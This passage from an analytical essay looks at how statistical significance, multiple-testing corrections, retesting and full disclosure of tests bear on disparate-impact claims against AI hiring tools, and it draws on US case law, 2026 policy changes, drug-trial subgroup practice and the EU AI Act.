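In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that chance becomes a doubtful explanation when a gap exceeds "two or three standard deviations". Courts have used this test in employment cases ever since. A fair process produces a gap of two standard deviations or more about 4.6% of the time, but a gap of three or more only about 0.27% of the time. A cut-off of three would satisfy the Bonferroni correction for up to 18 tests at the 5% level (own calculations).

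Experts also misdescribe the test. Campion wrote in a report to the court that a difference beyond two standard deviations has a 95% probability of not being due to chance alone. But a p-value is calculated by assuming that the difference is due to chance alone, so it cannot give the probability that this assumption is true. That probability also depends on how common discrimination is, as Kline and Walters showed with job applications.

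Courts disagree about whether a statistically significant gap must also be large. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), 78% of Black candidates and 90% of white candidates passed a written exam for police sergeants. The difference was 2.68 standard deviations, but the Second Circuit considered it too small, partly because it would have lost statistical significance if two more Black candidates had passed. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), more than 98% of Black police officers and more than 99% of white officers passed a drug test. The First Circuit held that plaintiffs do not have to prove practical significance, and let them rely on a statistically significant difference even though the pass rates easily satisfied the four-fifths rule. The Third Circuit decides the question case by case.

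The First Circuit's approach is riskier when employers screen applicants with software. An employer that screens a million applicants will have statistically significant gaps between almost any two groups, so a significance test would no longer filter out trivial claims. Plaintiffs would still have to overcome the employer's defence.

The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. When an employer's numbers are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere. This reduces noise but assumes that the procedure and applicants are comparable. The rule has limited force in court. McVerry quoted an earlier Third Circuit opinion that the rule "has not been particularly persuasive", at least as a requirement for bringing a case.

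### Claims that combine race, sex and age

In questions and answers published in 1979, the agencies behind the Guidelines told employers that they did not have to compare combined groups such as Black women. They reasoned that a procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have one on a combination of the two. Kearns and colleagues' classifier shows that this does not follow, because it selects half of each race and half of each sex but no Black women. The agencies added that the apparent exclusion of a combined group might suggest discrimination.

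After a judge refused to let five women sue General Motors as Black women, the Fifth Circuit held in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980) that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women fairly. In *Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk Gaming* (2020), the Tenth Circuit held that women over 40 can sue under Title VII for combined sex and age discrimination.

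*Karlo* only partly supports such claims. The Third Circuit stressed that age is continuous, while courts usually treat race and sex as categories. It reasoned that statistics that left out some Black test-takers would probably not show whether a test disadvantaged people because of race. That objection is weaker when a Black woman claims discrimination because of race and sex together, since the relevant group then includes every Black woman who took the test.

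Combined claims can also involve very small groups. A company with 500 applicants may have only 20 who are Black women over 50. Even if a court allows their claim, a group that small provides little statistical evidence. Plaintiffs may need other evidence, such as how the employer chose its criteria or how individual decisions changed when it applied them.

### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. The Supreme Court first accepted the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such claims low priority through Executive Order 14281, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

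The EEOC supported the plaintiffs in *Karlo* in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae*, but it has since reversed its position. In February 2026 its chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as currently interpreted. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered in June that they were not. According to National Law Review, the department holds that plaintiffs must prove both that a practice caused the disparity and that it was unreasonable.

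One of the Justice Department's main objections is that the Guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination, because employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their intent. Chance gaps strengthen this objection. Even a fair tool often fails the four-fifths rule when groups are small, and an employer can prevent such failures only by adjusting its selections by race or sex. But this also supports requiring significance tests and a correction for multiple tests, which would relieve most of the pressure while still allowing claims about large, well-supported gaps.

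The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private plaintiffs and those who rely on state law can still sue. Weeks later the EEOC rescinded two nearly 40-year-old documents, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Law360 reports that the agency has also sent the White House, for review, a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines.

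The Education Department followed in July by dropping its own disparate-impact rule, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, opposes the retreat. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that civil rights law is one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for AI hiring tools. Without disparate impact, an applicant would have to prove intent, which is difficult when even the employer cannot explain why its software rejected someone.

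The Supreme Court may soon affect the outcome. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a case about admissions to four selective middle schools in Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Parents claim that a race-neutral policy was designed to disadvantage Asian American pupils. The trial court dismissed the case because these pupils were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. That is a separate question from whether harm without intent is enough, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the ruling could have implications for employment law.

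States have meanwhile extended their own laws to AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. Under California rules that took effect in October 2025, courts can consider whether an employer tested its software for bias, and how thorough and recent the testing was. Neither state tells employers how to adjust their results for the number of groups they test. An employer that checks more groups may have a better defence in California, but it will have to explain more gaps that arose by chance.

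## Audit rules that take the number of tests into account

If audit rules accounted for the number of tests, employers that check more groups would have fewer gaps to explain that arose by chance. A rule could require a statistical correction for the number of tests, but with many groups this would hide most of the real gaps as well as the false ones. It would be better to screen groups by a loose standard, retest the flagged ones on new data, and accuse or penalise a firm only for gaps that appear again. Auditors and firms would also have to disclose every test they ran, since either can mislead by reporting only the results that suit them.

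### One audit of 1,000 groups

Suppose an auditor tests a tool on 1,000 separate groups of equal size. The tool puts 50 of them at the same disadvantage and treats the other 950 like everyone else. Each test is two-sided at the 5% level and has 80% power, and the results are independent. The z-score averages zero for a group that is not disadvantaged and 2.80 for one that is, 0.84 above the cut-off of 1.96 (all figures for this example are own calculations).

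Without a correction, the auditor would find, on average, 50 × 0.80 = 40 real gaps and 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 false ones. About half of the false ones would show a group as favoured, so an auditor who counts only disadvantaged groups would have about 24 false findings.

Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005 requires a z-score of 4.06. A disadvantaged group has about a 10% chance of reaching that score, so the auditor finds about five real gaps and almost no false ones.

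The Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off depends on the results, and here it is a p-value of about 0.00075, or a z-score of 3.37. Each disadvantaged group has a 28% chance of reaching it, so on average the audit produces about 14 real findings and 950 × 0.00075 = 0.7 false ones.

The auditor could instead retest the 88 groups flagged without a correction, using the same number of new people in each. At the 5% level, 40 × 0.80 = 32 real gaps and 47.5 × 0.05 = 2.4 false ones would appear again. The last two rows of the table apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the retest:

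| Rule | Real gaps found, of 50 | False findings | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40 | 48 | 54% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 14 | 0.7 | 5% |
| Bonferroni | 5 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Screen, then retest at 5% | 32 | 2.4 | 7% |
| Screen, then retest with Benjamini-Hochberg | 26 | 0.7 | 3% |
| The same, with twice as many people in the retest | 38 | 1.1 | 3% |

The retest does well because it concentrates the new data on the 88 groups where they are most useful, which takes only about 9% more data than the original audit. If the auditor had spread the same extra data over all 1,000 groups and applied Benjamini-Hochberg once, the audit would have found about 17 real gaps.

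Splitting the existing data into two halves, one for the screen and one for the retest, doesn't have this advantage. It would find about 13 real gaps and two false ones, which is slightly worse than a single Benjamini-Hochberg analysis of all the data.

The result also depends on how many groups are disadvantaged and how much power each test has. If only five groups were disadvantaged, a retest at 5% would confirm about three real gaps and 2.5 false ones, so nearly half of the confirmed gaps would be false. If 50 groups were disadvantaged but each test had only 20% power, which is optimistic for many intersectional groups, the retest would confirm two real gaps and 2.4 false ones. The retest therefore needs its own correction, based on the number of groups retested, and often a larger sample.

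### Why the standard should rise

The initial screen can use a loose standard because a false flag that leads only to a retest does little harm, whereas a real gap that the screen misses may never be investigated. An accusation needs stronger evidence because it can damage a firm's reputation or force it to abandon a sound tool. In the example, a group flagged by the screen has a 46% chance of being truly disadvantaged, which rises to 93% if the retest also flags it. If a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed discriminator, the rule requires 80% certainty, so an accusation would be justified only if the retest also flags the group.

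A group that passes the retest may still be disadvantaged. Of the 53 flagged groups whose gap does not reappear, eight are disadvantaged. That is 15%, three times the rate among all 1,000 groups, so it would be reasonable to keep monitoring all 53.

The main objection to retesting is that the harm continues while the auditor collects new data. Suppose a tool selects 30% of applicants from most groups but only 20% from a disadvantaged group. An auditor needs about 126 members of that group to detect the gap with 80% power, and about 13 of them miss out on selection because of it. During a retest of the same size, another 13 would miss out, or about 500 across the 40 disadvantaged groups that the screen flagged (own calculations). If the group sends the employer 126 applications a year, the retest takes a year.

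While waiting, the employer could have people review the tool's rejections in flagged groups, which would help the 40 groups with real gaps and do little harm in the other 48. If the tool can process altered applications, an auditor can also produce new test data in days, though such data cannot always replace data on real applicants.

The need for more data is a weaker objection when only a tenth of the groups are retested, but it still matters for rare groups. A small employer may never receive 126 applications from Black women over 50, and would have to combine its data with data from similar employers or examine how the tool makes its decisions.

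Retesting a gap on new data protects only against chance. Biased arrest records, or a job test that measures the wrong skill, would produce the same misleading gap in every retest.

### How drug regulators treat subgroups

Medicine has dealt with the same problem for decades. In ISIS-2, a trial of about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks, 9.4% of those given aspirin died within a month, compared with 11.8% of the others. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) recounts that the researchers also divided the patients by astrological sign to show how unreliable subgroup results can be. Aspirin seemed to halve the death rate among Capricorns. When the researchers combined the signs with the least promising results, Libra and Gemini, aspirin seemed useless, with 150 deaths among patients given it and 147 among the others.

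If aspirin worked equally well for every sign, we would expect about 131 of those 297 deaths to be among patients who took it. The actual number, 150, is 2.2 standard deviations higher, which would be significant at 5% for two signs chosen in advance. But when there are twelve equal groups, the two with the worst results will, when combined, differ from the overall result by about 1.9 standard deviations on average through chance alone, so chance could easily produce a gap this large (own calculations).

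Doctors have made the same mistake with real groups. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin for people who had recently had a mini-stroke (transient ischaemic attack). The trial's subgroup results suggested that aspirin did not help women, but only 179 of the 585 patients were women. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aspirin for this use in men only, and did not include women until 1998. A regulator makes a similar error by treating a small group's statistically insignificant result as proof that a hiring tool is fair to that group.

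When a drug works overall, assessors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new drugs for the EU, look for subgroups in which it may work less well or do more harm. EMA's *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) advises against correcting this search for multiple comparisons, because the results only indicate where to look further. It also recommends significance levels above 5% for tests of whether the drug's effect differs between subgroups. Assessors then judge any difference they find by whether it has a plausible biological reason and whether other trials show it too.

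The EMA is much stricter when a company wants to use a subgroup to rescue a failed trial. The company should usually run another trial. In the rare cases where this is not feasible, the company needs a plausible mechanism, strong statistical evidence and, normally, the same result in other trials. But when there is a credible sign of harm, the guideline allows precautionary action before the evidence is conclusive.

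This is a good model for audits, but there are important differences:

- Trials assign treatments at random, while the groups in an audit may differ in qualifications, location or the jobs they apply for.
- Peto suggests using the overall result as a guide for every subgroup and giving little weight to the subgroup's own result. That is sensible for aspirin and star signs. In an audit, it would mean presuming that a tool treats Black women like the average applicant, which is the very thing in doubt. GPT-3.5, for example, gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones, so its average said little about either.
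- A drug stays the same between trials, but a vendor may update its software. A retest of the new version cannot confirm a gap in the old one.
- Companies must prove that a drug works before they sell it, whereas many audits examine tools that employers already use.

### Naming groups in advance

An auditor who tests fewer groups can use a less strict cut-off. In the 1,000-group example, an audit using Bonferroni has a 10% chance of detecting a given group's disadvantage. If the auditor names ten groups in advance and tests only those, the chance rises to 50% for each disadvantaged group among them, but the audit cannot find a gap in any other group.

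The auditor can also do both. For example, the auditor could assign half of the 5% error limit to the ten named groups and half to the other 990. A disadvantaged group would then have a 41% chance of detection if it was on the list and an 8% chance if it was not (own calculations). Adding the open search therefore reduces the chance of detection for the named groups fairly little, though the search also finds little without a retest.

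Planning a subgroup analysis in advance helps little unless the plan is narrow. Peto would take a single planned subgroup analysis somewhat more seriously if the researchers had also predicted the direction of the difference, but warns that trials that plan several can still get important answers wrong. An auditor would similarly name the group, the measure and the expected disadvantage in advance, and give a reason for expecting it, such as a history of discrimination or a gap in the training data.

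A vendor who writes the list could also abuse it by leaving out the group most likely to reveal a problem. In drug trials, the EMA does not let assessors dismiss an adverse subgroup finding just because the company had not planned to examine that subgroup, since doing so would give companies a reason to leave such subgroups out of their plans.

A regulator could set a short list of groups and measures for every audit and let auditors search beyond it. If the search found a disparity in another group, that group would be added to the list for the retest. Because the auditor would name the group before the retest, the correction for multiple testing would depend only on the number of groups in the retest.

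### Firms that search for a pass

An auditor can test many groups and report the worst result, but a firm can also keep testing until it gets a result it likes.

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) use "discrimination-hacking" to mean choosing a model that looks fair in one sample but will not be fair in use, which a firm can do by accident. They trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston to reduce the gap between men's and women's selection rates, and repeated this for ten random splits into training and test data. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, had the widest average gap, at 20.1 percentage points, compared with 9.0 to 10.6 for the others. But in one of the ten splits its gap was only 6.7 points, the narrowest of the four. A firm that published only that split could present logistic regression as the fairest model, even though it had the widest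 gap on average.

A firm could easily do this on purpose. Suppose a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, a true impact ratio of 0.67. In a test with 200 of each, the measured ratio has about a 15% chance of being at least 0.8. If the firm runs ten such tests on separate samples, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80% (own calculations).

Firms can have good reason to try many models. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that they should look for equally accurate models with smaller disparities and document why they did not pursue others. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives firms a way to show they have searched enough. But a firm should not report the same result it used to choose the model. It should report the disparity measured on a separate set of data, where an unfair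 model that first passed by luck would have only a 15% chance of passing again.

Even this does not show how a model will perform elsewhere. Black and colleagues also trained models on data from one part of Boston and tested them in another, and the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points.

### Changing the groups or the measure

A firm can also change how it measures fairness without changing the model. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, distinguish choosing convenient groups from choosing a convenient measure. They trained a model to predict how much medical care people would use, then compared Black and white people on 12 fairness measures. Eight indicated bias against Black people and four indicated bias against white people.

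They also show what a Bonferroni correction for all 134 yes-or-no attributes in the data does to three of the racial gaps:

| Measure | Gap in points | 95% interval, no correction | Interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the outcome whom the model identifies | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Selection rate | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

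Only the gap in selection rates remains significant, although Meding and Hagendorff name the error rate instead in their text. They use the table to argue for corrections, but it also shows how a firm could misuse them. The gap in error rates would remain significant after a correction for up to about 70 attributes (own calculation), so a firm could make it insignificant by adding dozens of attributes that nobody suspects of causing discrimination. This is another reason for a regulator to decide which comparisons count towards the correction.

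In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) evaluated each of 61,440 models in 28 ways, using the same fairness measure each time. The measure was the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates between racial groups, on a scale from 0 (equal) to 1. They varied whether they merged all minorities into one group, whether they left out some small groups, and whether they used all the test data or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9 across the 28 evaluations. One fairly typical model scored 0.64 with all the data and every group included, but 0 under another evaluation.

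Much of this variation probably comes from tiny groups. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the training data, and a single prediction can move the rate for a group of one or two people from 0 to 1. The high scores may therefore be as misleading as the low ones.

Firms have even more choices when they test generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a yes or no. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues point out in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) that results can change with the method for provoking biased answers, the length of the conversation and settings that users can alter later.

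### Disclosing every test

A full record of the tests protects against selective reporting by both critics and firms. If a critic reports a gap with a p-value of 0.01, that is fairly strong evidence if it came from a single planned test, but not if it was the lowest p-value from 1,000 tests. If a firm reports an impact ratio of 0.82, readers would judge it differently if they knew that nine other runs gave ratios below 0.8.

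Simson and colleagues recommend running every plausible combination of choices and publishing the whole range of results. Meding and Hagendorff are less sure about publishing every measure, because contradictory results could make fairness look like a matter of taste. They would report only measures that the auditor can justify, though they accept that showing every measure can uncover hidden assumptions. An auditor can meet both concerns by naming and justifying the main measure in advance and publishing the others in an appendix.

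A firm may still run tests it doesn't record. Black and colleagues suggest that firms should log their analyses and register their plans in advance, but registration offers little protection if the firm has already seen the data. They also suggest that regulators test models on data that firms have never seen. This would be harder to manipulate, but the regulator would have to replace the data regularly, because developers can gradually adapt their models even to a hidden test.

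Disclosure could also discourage testing, since each published gap might lead to a lawsuit. A regulator could reduce this risk by stating that screening results are reasons to retest and not evidence of a violation, although the statement could not bind private plaintiffs.

Old audits also have to remain available. In New York City, Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often erased an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The researchers found no public collection of the audits and had to save their own copies. With a central register, anyone could retest a low ratio by checking whether it appeared again the next year.

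### The EU AI Act and technical standards

The EU AI Act already contains parts of this approach. It classes hiring tools as high-risk systems. Article 10 requires their providers to examine training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to address any they find. Article 9 requires providers to define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance and test their systems against them. Providers must also keep test logs and all test reports in their technical documentation, which authorities can demand but the public cannot.

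The Act does not mention corrections for multiple tests. It also does not set a minimum group size, specify which groups to compare, or define how large a disparity is acceptable. A provider could therefore define its thresholds in advance, as Article 9 requires, and still choose groups too small to reveal a problem.

These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, for hiring tools, until December 2027 at the latest.

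For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires evaluations with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Zollo and colleagues object that the Act and similar frameworks do not define clear measures or test procedures, so firms can comply by running uninformative tests. They partly blame researchers, who have yet to develop reliable methods that regulators could adopt.

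Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on managing bias, prEN 18283. Such standards are voluntary, but under the Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A rule on multiple tests or small groups would therefore have more influence in a harmonised standard than in most guidance.

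The existing international documents deal mainly with concepts and procedures. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes sources of bias and measures of fairness, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. IEEE 7003 (2024) calls for developers to keep a "bias profile" that records how they considered bias throughout a system's life. In the United States, Special Publication 1270 (2022) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "data dredging" (testing huge numbers of hypotheses until some look significant) as a form of bias, but prescribes no correction. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) calls for organisations to evaluate fairness and document the results, but does not address the number of tests or the size of groups.
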